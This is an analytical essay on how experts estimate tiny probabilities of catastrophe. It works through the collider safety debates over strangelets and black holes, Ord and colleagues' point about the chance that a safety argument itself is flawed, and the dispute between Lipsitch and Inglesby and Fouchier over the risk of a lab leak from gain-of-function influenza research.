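An upper bound on a risk is reassuring only if a risk that high would be acceptable. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) applied this test to RHIC in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The supernova bound allows a two in a hundred million chance of disaster over the planned ten years, and multiplying that by a world population of six billion gives up to 120 expected deaths. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd". Kent answered that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk-averse society should like a small chance of killing everybody even less. He also compared the bound with British guidelines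 on radioactive waste, which tolerate at most a one in a million yearly chance of an event that kills about five people. By the same standard, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁵, or 10⁻²² if future generations count too. Kent conceded that such figures leave out the benefits of the research.

Physicists had also misdescribed their own bounds. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their bound of two in a billion a year, the expected number of catastrophes over that period would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they deleted such remarks, declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, and based their case on theory. But as Kent understood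 it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

Some of the bounds were also weaker than they looked. Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon's survival to set their bound at the rate that would have produced, on average, one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's lifetime. At that rate the Moon would still have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against the rate. A bound with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

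An estimate is not necessarily better than a bound. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and gave good physical reasons why it would not. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later reportedly said that he would have stopped if the chance had exceeded three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that gives such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had probably made the number up.

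### Assumptions behind the bounds

Dar and colleagues described their limit as "fool-proof", but Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several ways it could fail. Dar and colleagues had assumed that a strangelet moving at up to a tenth of the speed of light would survive collisions with hydrogen in space. Their bound varies with the cube of that speed, so if the true limit is a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound is a thousand times weaker. They had also assumed that strangelets last until stars form around them. A strangelet that decayed after, say, one second could easily reach ordinary matter at RHIC but would decay in space long before a star formed around it. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that under such conditions the bound "evaporates".

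The lunar bounds depend on which nuclei can make strangelets when they collide. The Moon's survival is useful evidence if collisions with iron are as likely to make strangelets as gold-on-gold collisions, but it provides no bound if only gold-on-gold collisions can make them, because the Moon and cosmic rays contain too little gold. Kent argued more generally that nobody can be more confident in a bound than in the assumptions used to derive it. To claim a risk below two in a billion, a physicist needs similar confidence that strangelets behave as the calculation requires, and neither group had justified that confidence.

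The vacuum-decay bound had a different gap, an observation selection effect, because it relies on the observers having survived. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warned that many such bounds gave a false sense of security. The supernova bound does not have this problem, since an exploding star in another galaxy does not kill the astronomers who see it. For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom turned to other planets and very old stars. Nobody can see vacuum decay coming, so they used the Earth's age instead. If decay often wiped out whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given planet less than about once in a billion years. Using Jaffe and colleagues' estimate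 that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

Kent disputes that this closed the gap. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* identifies "a fundamental error" in the reasoning about the Earth's age. If catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to last 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so the date of formation is no evidence about the rate. The inference works only for catastrophes that also stop planets from forming. Asteroids and strangelets don't, but vacuum decay plausibly would, and that was the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the Earth's age. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that on Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions, nature triggers these events only ten times as often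 as accelerators would, which raises the bound a hundredfold.

### The probability that the argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this history into a general rule. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, which the report cannot itself guarantee. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with A true or with A false, so

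P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X|A). In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid and a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. The reader also thinks that, even if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

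P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, and reading the billion more carefully would not help. The same is true when a report calls a catastrophe impossible, since that only sets P(X|A) to zero.

A flaw could mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. The correction matters much less when the reported risk is larger. Adding one in a million to the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of one in 20,000 would raise it by 2%.

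### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Analysts usually divide their doubts into parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. Ord and colleagues thought this too crude, because neither category covers a slip in the arithmetic or a failure of the underlying science. They divided the soundness of an argument into an adequate theory (T), an adequate model (M) and correct calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

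For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is the law of gravity. The model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation uses the theory and the model to produce a probability. "Adequate" means good enough for the question, so Newton's law may be adequate for the asteroid even though Einstein's is more accurate.

Ord and colleagues' example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. A model failed in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The example of a failed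 calculation is the Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Calculation errors are the easiest of the three to count. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that staff get about 1–2% of doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on the doses being right. Risk analysts probably make fewer errors because they have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubted that the analysts' error rate is many orders of magnitude lower. They suggested a rate of one error per thousand simple calculations.

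They then looked at the supernova bound, which takes about 30 steps. Even if the chance of an error is only one in 10,000 at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

This is more than a million times the bound of two in a billion, but it is not the chance of a disaster, because some errors would make the bound too high and others would barely change it. For example, if the supernova rate were wrong by a factor of two, the bound would only double.

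### Layers of argument

A safety case depends less on any single argument if it includes others. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave several for the LHC in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, beginning with the reasons to expect that any black holes the LHC produced would evaporate. Physicists have derived Hawking radiation in several different ways, and quantum mechanics implies more generally that a heavy object will decay unless a conservation law prevents it. No known law would prevent these black holes from decaying, and they should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

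Giddings and Mangano then supposed that all of this was wrong and that the black holes were stable. Cosmic rays would also make them, often with an electric charge, since the colliding quarks carry charge. Matter slows charged particles, so the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV (a unit physicists use for both mass and energy), and the Sun would stop heavier ones, including any the LHC could make. Both the Earth and the Sun have lasted billions of years, so charged black holes are evidently no threat.

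Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays could fly through the Earth and the Sun, while some made by the LHC might move slowly enough to stay in the Earth. Giddings and Mangano therefore calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole could grow there. Its growth rate depends on the distance beyond which gravity follows its ordinary law. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, well within the billion years or more that astronomers know some have lasted. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at every distance. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide further evidence. Where the physics was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the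 worst case, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

Ord and colleagues admired this structure, but layers of argument that share an assumption can fail together, as a reactor's backup pumps can when they share a cable. Suppose the first of three arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If a flaw in it makes the second fail half the time, and flaws in both make the third fail half the time, the chance that all three fail is one in 4,000.

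In the black-hole case, a shared assumption helps the safety argument. A black hole loses its charge by quantum effects much like those that make it evaporate. If physicists are wrong about those effects, black holes may be stable, but they would probably also keep their charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them. Black holes would be dangerous only if they lost their charge but did not evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they could not strictly exclude it, because evaporation involves the black hole's horizon and the loss of charge happens outside the horizon. Errors in the growth rate may also cancel, since a black hole that grew faster than expected in the Earth would probably also grow faster in a white dwarf.

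The arguments from white dwarfs and neutron stars share a less benign assumption, that enough energetic cosmic rays hit the stars. If the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, fewer of them can make black holes, and both arguments weaken. Giddings and Mangano addressed this by recalculating for heavy nuclei and considering neutrinos as a separate source. In the strangelet case, Kent pointed out that the theoretical arguments and the astronomical bounds are not independent, because physicists need theory to derive the bounds. A more powerful collider needs its own analysis. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV machine and ruled out charged stable black holes there.

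### Where the missing probabilities could come from

Ord and colleagues based their estimate of one in a thousand partly on retractions. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treated this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The retraction rate is only a rough guide to errors in a physics safety report. Such reports get more scrutiny than most medical papers, which should make errors rarer, but their authors may badly want a reassuring answer.

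*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper that applies the argument to the LHC, suggests a one in ten or one in a hundred chance that the safety assessment is wrong. It relies partly on a finding that about a tenth of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong. Ord and colleagues attribute those errors largely to rounding and copying, and a rounding error would rarely change whether a collider is judged safe.

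Errors in the collider papers seem to be common but mostly harmless. Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their remarks about margins, Dar and colleagues were wrong about the 500 million years, and Tegmark and Bostrom's correction may also contain an error. Kent doubled one of Jaffe and colleagues' bounds when he copied it, and corrected this only in 2015, after a reader queried it. None of these errors made a catastrophe physically more plausible. If "flaw" covers all of them, P(not A) is far above one in a thousand, but P(X|not A) must then be very small. If it covers only flaws that leave no good reason to believe in safety, P(X|not A) may be larger, but retraction rates do not measure how often such flaws occur. Combining the frequency of flaws under the broad definition with P(X|not A) under the narrow one therefore exaggerates the risk.

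Ord and colleagues say that P(X|not A) is the harder number to find. They ask how small it would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, the flaw term must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, P(X|not A) must then be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume so low a value without a substantial argument, and conclude that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

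Jaffe and colleagues had already partly answered this when they defended RHIC, writing that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray bounds do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If a safety argument fails, the risk has to be estimated from whatever else is known about the danger, which for strangelets includes the four conditions. If each has a one in a hundred chance of holding and they are independent, P(X|not A) is 10⁻⁸, and a 0.3% chance of a flaw adds almost nothing to the published bound. If each has a one in ten chance, P(X|not A) is 10⁻⁴ and the flaw term is 3 × 10⁻⁷, well above the bound. The conditions all depend on the same incompletely understood forces between quarks, so treating them as independent probably gives too low a number. The formula therefore cannot establish whether RHIC was safe, but it shows that the safety case needed a justified estimate of P(X|not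 A).

### Dropping a pencil

If a tiny chance of error is enough to rule out running a collider, it might seem to rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so dropping it is no more likely to cause one than not dropping it. This reply works for the pencil, but a determined critic can invent a mechanism for almost any action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends caution about small chances of enormous harm, calls the objection reasonable and says that any practical response must rely on expertise. Somebody must judge which mechanisms deserve attention, and that judgement can also be wrong.

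Kent was less worried about paralysis. He thought that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the RHIC bounds considerably, though with some delay. Ord and colleagues recommend having other scientists repeat the calculations, using independent theories to make separate estimates, and having a second team try to prove that the danger is real. They believe such checks could often cut the probability of error by several orders of magnitude.

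Their argument applies to their own paper too. They suppose, pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The reported one in a billion then becomes

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

still a hundred times the original figure. This answers a reader who doubts the formula, but the formula is a theorem of probability and few people would dispute it. The numbers put into it are much easier to doubt. A reader who accepts the formula and the one in a thousand chance of a flaw, but thinks a flawed report would leave only a one in a million chance of catastrophe, gets two in a billion instead of one in a million.

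## Laboratory-made pandemics and a calculation with two answers

Ord and colleagues wrote about physics, but their warning about very small probabilities applies wherever experts vouch for the safety of their own work. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread among mammals. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, H5N1 kills around 60% of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily from person to person. Critics feared that the altered virus might infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic.

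Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, though scientists dispute exactly what the term covers. Michael Selgelid describes the political response in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethics paper commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments from January 2012 to February 2013. In 2014, after mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and called for a study of the risks and benefits.

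While that study was getting under way, supporters and opponents of the research published their own estimates in the journal *mBio*. Both started from the same accident record and multiplied the same kinds of factors, but their answers differ by a factor of about 40 million.

### Four factors

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, supported the pause. Their 2014 paper, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, gave a short example of the calculation they wanted impartial analysts to carry out in full.

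They began with American laboratories that handle "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins under special federal control. Between 2004 and 2010 these laboratories reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the chance that an infected worker starts a global outbreak, they took 5% to 60% from several models. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. For the share of infected people who die, they used 60% as the worst case, close to the recorded figure for H5N1, and 1% for a much weakened version. With a world population of seven billion, the calculation is

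P(pandemic) = 0.002 × (0.05 to 0.6) = 0.01% to 0.12% per laboratory-year

Deaths = 7 billion × (0.24 to 0.38) × (0.01 to 0.6) = 17 million to 1.6 billion.

The paper gave the range of deaths as 2 million to 1.4 billion. It also gave an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, but 0.01% of 2 million is 200, so the 2 million was probably missing a zero. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Erratum*, published in February 2015, changed the range to 20 million to 1.6 billion and the expected toll to between 2,000 and 1.6 million. It replaced the seventh paragraph of their risk analysis, although the wrong range first appears in the sixth. Daniel Rozell, who studies risk analysis at Stony Brook University, still quoted the old range that July in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, and Selgelid took it from him a year later.

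At the top of the corrected range, a pandemic kills about 23% of the world's population. That falls between the 10% and 25% markers in *Climate Endgame*, so it is a global catastrophe only by the lower one. Klotz (2019), a biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, asks whether laboratory-made viruses are an existential risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation can't be used to answer that, because it covers only the deaths and not what the survivors do.

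Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge their numbers and raised some objections themselves. Their estimate could be too high, because most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. On the other hand, they counted infections only at level 3 but divided by the laboratory-years of registered laboratories at every level, because nobody had published separate totals. Their 0.2% is therefore a minimum for the average level 3 laboratory in the record.

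They also used a second record, from the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work between 1982 and 2003. That is about 1% for each full-time worker-year. The select-agent record gives four infections in 70,000 person-years, or about 0.006%, so the choice of record alone can change the estimated risk per worker by a factor of about 165, before considering any particular virus or laboratory. Much of the gap may arise because the select-agent record counts everyone with permission to enter, however rarely they do, while the institute counted hours of work. The institute's record is also older, and safety practice may have improved since.

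### One event in 33 billion years

Lipsitch presented these calculations at a symposium in December 2014, where Fouchier responded, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". A month later, Fouchier published his own numbers in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He mainly objected that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used a historical average and ignored the precautions in laboratories like his.

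None of the infections in the select-agent record involved a virus, so Fouchier put the rate for viruses below one in 70,000 person-years. He then reduced it three times. Workers at Erasmus handle the virus inside airtight cabinets, wear protective equipment and work with animals in pairs, and he assumed that this made infection at least ten times less likely. They are vaccinated, which he took to prevent 65% of infections, and they receive an antiviral drug after any suspected exposure, which he took to prevent 80% of the rest:

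1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁷ per person-year.

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected less than one infection in a million years.

Fouchier also reduced the 5% to 60% chance of spread. He assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would give off a hundred times less virus. Quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 over five days to one partner or nobody, which he counted as another factor of 100. He halved the result because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people:

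(0.05 to 0.6) × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying the upper figure by one infection in a million years gives 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, or once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this "negligible", since the Earth is only about five billion years old. The lower figure would give once in 400 billion years.

Some later accounts misreport this result. Rozell says Fouchier expected a pandemic every 33 billion years, but Fouchier's estimate was for an infection "with onward transmission", which need not become a pandemic. Undark gives the yearly chance of an outbreak as 0.0000000003%, which is Fouchier's figure for a single worker. His figure for the whole laboratory is ten times higher.

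### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

The table starts from the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and changes one assumption at a time until it reaches Fouchier's estimate. Fouchier started from their range for global spread, so the two results are close enough in meaning to compare. The last row drops the assumption that three of his safety measures work independently.

| Assumption changed | Before | After | Orders of magnitude | Yearly chance for one laboratory |
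|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1 in 850 |
| Reference class: count only viral infections | 4 infections | None, so up to 3 with 95% confidence | 0.1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Zero events: how to read "none" | Up to 3 | Less than 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 3,400 |
| People with access | 34, the average in the record | 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Extra containment and training | No credit | Tenfold | 1.0 | 1 in 120,000 |
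| Vaccination | No credit | Prevents 65% | 0.5 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Antiviral treatment | No credit | Prevents 80% | 0.7 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Virus given off by an infected worker | No credit | Hundredfold less | 2.0 | 1 in 170 million |
| Quarantine | No credit | Hundredfold | 2.0 | 1 in 17 billion |
| Adaptation to ferrets | No credit | Twofold | 0.3 | 1 in 33 billion |
| Independence: one infection in ten goes unnoticed | Treatment, lower shedding and quarantine always work | All three fail together in that case | −3.7 | 1 in 7 million |

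Credit for safety measures accounts for 6.2 of the 7.6 orders of magnitude between the two estimates. The two factors of 100, both round numbers, account for four orders of magnitude. In the row on access, Fouchier worked per person and multiplied by ten, so he assumed, without discussing it, that a laboratory with a third of the usual number of people has a third of the usual risk. That may be roughly right, but it fails if most of the people counted in the record seldom entered the laboratory.

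### What a record without infections shows

If the yearly chance of an infection is p, the chance that n laboratory-years pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Fouchier's limit for p was 1/n, a rate at which a clean record would still have about a 37% chance, like the Moon's survival in the strangelet bound. To find a rate that the record makes implausible, an analyst can ask when a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

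(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* appeared on the same day as Fouchier's letter and applied the rule to his figures. With 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is 0.15%, not far below their original 0.2%. Fouchier's 1/n is defensible as a best guess, because someone who started out thinking all rates equally likely would arrive at an average close to it. But he wrote "less than", which makes it an upper limit, and it is only a third of what that limit should be.

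He also removed the bacterial infections from the count but left the bacterial laboratories in the total. The total should have included only level 3 laboratories that work on viruses, but no such figure was public. If those laboratories made up a quarter of the 2,044 laboratory-years, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.6%, which is higher than the estimate Fouchier set out to correct. Narrowing a reference class to the most similar cases makes the comparison fairer but leaves less evidence.

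Fouchier could point to a more specific record, a decade of influenza transmission studies in which nobody had recorded a laboratory infection. If six laboratories had worked for all ten years, sixty laboratory-years without an infection would set an upper limit of 5% a year on the infection rate per laboratory, 25 times higher than Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate. At their rate, the expected number of infections is only 0.12, so both sides would have predicted no infections. The same problem arises with death rates. None of the six ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, and Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that this is compatible with a true death rate of up to 46%.

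Using a longer record reopens the dispute over which accidents to count. Fouchier wrote that more than a century of influenza research had produced no recorded release. Some scientists think a laboratory accident caused the influenza epidemic of 1977, but he replied that nobody knows what happened and that containment was limited then anyway. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited infections from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom, and argued that laboratories everywhere tend to underreport such incidents. According to Undark, SARS viruses alone had escaped at least five times in the two decades before 2022. Fouchier can fairly answer that these accidents happened in other laboratories, but he still needs evidence that the differences between those laboratories and his lower the risk by several orders of magnitude.

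### Safety measures that fail together

Lipsitch and Inglesby called both the factor of ten for better containment and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. Fouchier had conceded that nobody had measured the effect of individual precautions, yet he described his estimates as conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby had some clinical data on how much virus a treated worker gives off. An antiviral drug reduces infectiousness about fivefold, and a well-matched vaccine reduces it by a further factor of 1.7 at best. Together they reduce it by a factor of five to eight, whereas Fouchier used a factor of 100. In his factor for quarantine, Fouchier also assumed that the worker's partner is no more likely to catch the virus than any other contact, which seems wrong for someone who shares the worker's home.

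They also suspected double counting. Many workers in the select-agent record were already vaccinated against the pathogens they handled and got prompt treatment after an accident. The number of recorded infections already partly reflects these precautions, so subtracting for vaccines and drugs again makes the risk look too low.

Fouchier credits treatment, reduced shedding and quarantine with reducing the risk by a combined factor of 50,000. Multiplying the factors for each measure treats them as independent, but drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. A modelling study cited by Rozell and by Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an escape goes undetected at 5% to 15%. If it is 10%, and the three measures do nothing in those cases, together they cannot reduce the risk more than about tenfold, however well they work in the other cases. This is slightly unfair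 to Fouchier, because a vaccine would still give some protection to a worker who had not noticed the exposure.

Sometimes all the precautions fail at once, as in three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, when staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they believed it was harmless. The recipients worked without that laboratory's cabinets or quarantine plans. Fouchier did not see how these incidents affected his estimate, since nobody had become infected. His critics thought the incidents showed that staff do not reliably follow the procedures on which the estimate depends. Rozell observes that the two sides disagreed about what counts as evidence as well as about the method.

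Lipsitch and Inglesby ended their reply with Ord and colleagues' argument but did not put numbers into it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that Fouchier's credits are wrong and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, one in 10,000 a year, applies to his laboratory. The yearly risk is then at least one in ten million, over 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has the opposite weakness. Their range does not explicitly account for airtight cabinets, vaccines or quarantine, which surely reduce the risk somewhat. They agreed that an estimate for a particular laboratory should take its precautions into account, but left impartial assessors to decide how much difference those precautions make. Their figures are better evidence about the average level 3 laboratory than about Fouchier's.

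### Deaths and benefits

Fouchier also thought the death tolls were unrealistic. He argued that doctors tend to miss mild cases of H5N1, so the true death rate may be far below 60%, and that viruses that adapt to one species often become weaker in another. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence that many cases had been missed, though they did not consider the question settled.

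They also noticed that if ferrets are a poor guide to danger in humans, the experiments are less useful as well as less risky. Researchers had justified the experiments partly by claiming that changes which help a virus spread between ferrets are a sign of danger to people. If such viruses are usually harmless to people, warnings based on those changes are usually false. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that a quarter of the altered viruses are dangerous in humans. The risk would then fall by a factor of four, but in three out of four warnings based on the research, health officials would be responding to the wrong virus. An analyst who assumes that ferrets are a poor guide when calculating the risk has to assume the same when calculating the benefit.

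### One laboratory or thirty

Fouchier's estimate covers a single laboratory, but a government that funds a line of research is responsible for the risk from all of them. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, therefore calculated the chance E that at least one infection gets out into the community from n laboratories in y years:

E = 1 − (1 − P₁)ⁿʸ,

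where P₁ is the yearly chance for one laboratory. He assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years. At 0.2% per laboratory-year, E is 45%. At a tenth of that rate, his own guess for a laboratory with rigorous safety practices, it is about 6%. At Fouchier's one in a million it is 0.03%.

Klotz considered even 0.03% too high. He assumed that one escaped infection in ten starts a pandemic, which infects 20% of the world and kills 10% of those infected, or 140 million people. The expected toll is 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory-year. He wrote that no ethics committee would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

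Fouchier and Klotz had been counting different things without realising it. Fouchier's *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015) answered that "just over a handful" of laboratories had worked on airborne transmission of bird flu, all with rigorous precautions. Klotz explained in NIH's *Combined Public Comments* (2015) that he had meant research on every pathogen covered by the funding pause, including SARS, and admitted that he should perhaps have listed them. He had doubled the 15 projects subject to the pause to allow for work elsewhere.

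The number of laboratories matters less here than the exchange between Klotz and Fouchier suggests. Assuming six laboratories instead of 30 would cut the total risk by a factor of five but leave the 14 deaths per laboratory-year unchanged. That figure depends heavily on the one in ten chance of a pandemic, which Klotz took from the literature instead of using Fouchier's estimate of at most 3 in 100,000. With Fouchier's estimate, the expected toll falls to about one death per laboratory every 240 years. Klotz therefore accepted only half of Fouchier's claim when he said the risk was too great even if every laboratory were as safe as Fouchier claimed. He rejected the low estimate for a pandemic because he reasoned that a laboratory cannot control an infection nobody has noticed.

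In his reply, Fouchier conceded that his factor of ten needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses under study, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus from the laboratory.

Other estimates from the same period are hard to compare because each uses its own unit. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) estimates a 5% to 27% chance of a pandemic over ten years across all laboratories working with such pathogens. Lipsitch and Inglesby had given risks per laboratory-year and per worker-year. Lipsitch asked the government's advisers to choose a unit before the official assessment began, and pointed out that two laboratories working for three years carry about six times the risk of one laboratory working for one year.

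### An assessment too long to check

The government assigned that assessment to Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which finished it in 2016. It was 1,021 pages long. Undark reports that one of its models, for a virus that infects birds, included how much air a duck breathes per minute.

Gryphon estimated that accidental infections from American influenza or coronavirus laboratories would occur once every 3 to 8.5 years, each with roughly a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a global pandemic. If the first figure covers all such laboratories together, as it appears to, these estimates imply one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. The 1 in 250 chance is about a twelfth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate for global spread and over 100 times Fouchier's highest, though Gryphon's figure covers a broader set of viruses.

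Gryphon's analysts placed little trust in such figures. They had little data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories, and the United States had no standard system for recording accidents and near misses. They also could not estimate how often someone might release a pathogen on purpose. Rocco Casagrande, the firm's co-founder, told Undark that the firm discussed absolute risk in the report only because it had to, and that the report explained why doing so was a bad idea. He put more weight on the report's comparisons between types of research, for the same reason that regulators kept using WASH-1400 to compare reactor designs after they had stopped trusting its overall risk estimate.

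Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who advised the government on the process, thought Gryphon had done a conscientious job. But he called the result "essentially unauditable" because of its length and complex analyses. Hardly anyone will find and dispute an assumption stated somewhere in 1,021 pages, even though it is not strictly hidden. Fouchier's letter was about three pages long, and his critics could challenge almost every factor in it. Its brevity made checking possible, though the missing zero shows that it did not guarantee anyone would check.

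Casagrande came to agree that the report was too complex. He compared it to the Bible, from which people can take whatever supports their case, and wondered whether two pages on specific risks and benefits would have been more useful. Two pages could mislead in other ways, as the executive summary of WASH-1400 did. Readers would need a short version that identifies the few assumptions that most affect the answer, and the full report to check them.

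### Policy and data since the pause

NIH resumed funding in 2017 under a new framework, under which health officials must review a risk-benefit analysis before recommending a project. The reviews are private, so outsiders cannot see which estimates officials rely on. Rozell thought the new rules looked much like the old ones and wondered whether the whole exercise had been for show. Officials began reviewing the framework in February 2022, and in May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy to replace it. In May 2025, just before that policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to revise or replace the policy.

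The accident data have improved, but not enough to settle the dispute. Klotz obtained nearly 200 incident reports from NIH through a freedom of information request. Most of the accidents infected nobody, but in several cases workers went home and later tested positive for diseases such as tuberculosis. In one of his later calculations, laboratories like Fouchier's have a 2.37% chance of starting a pandemic in five years. Klotz thinks the data are good enough to support a specific figure, but Casagrande disagrees.

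According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019), human error accounted for 79.3% of the incidents that American laboratories reported between 2009 and 2015, even if every failure of protective equipment is counted as an equipment fault rather than a human error. This matters for Fouchier's tenfold credit for containment, which depends on people using the equipment properly as well as on the equipment itself.

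Casagrande's team has since begun to measure such errors by watching how often people spill things or forget to wash their hands before they leave. These observations could eventually replace some of the assumed factors. He doubts that they will capture the worst mistakes, such as a worker going out after being told to stay at home because of a possible exposure. Fouchier's hundredfold reduction in risk for quarantine assumes that this almost never happens.

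## The value of preventing engineered pandemics

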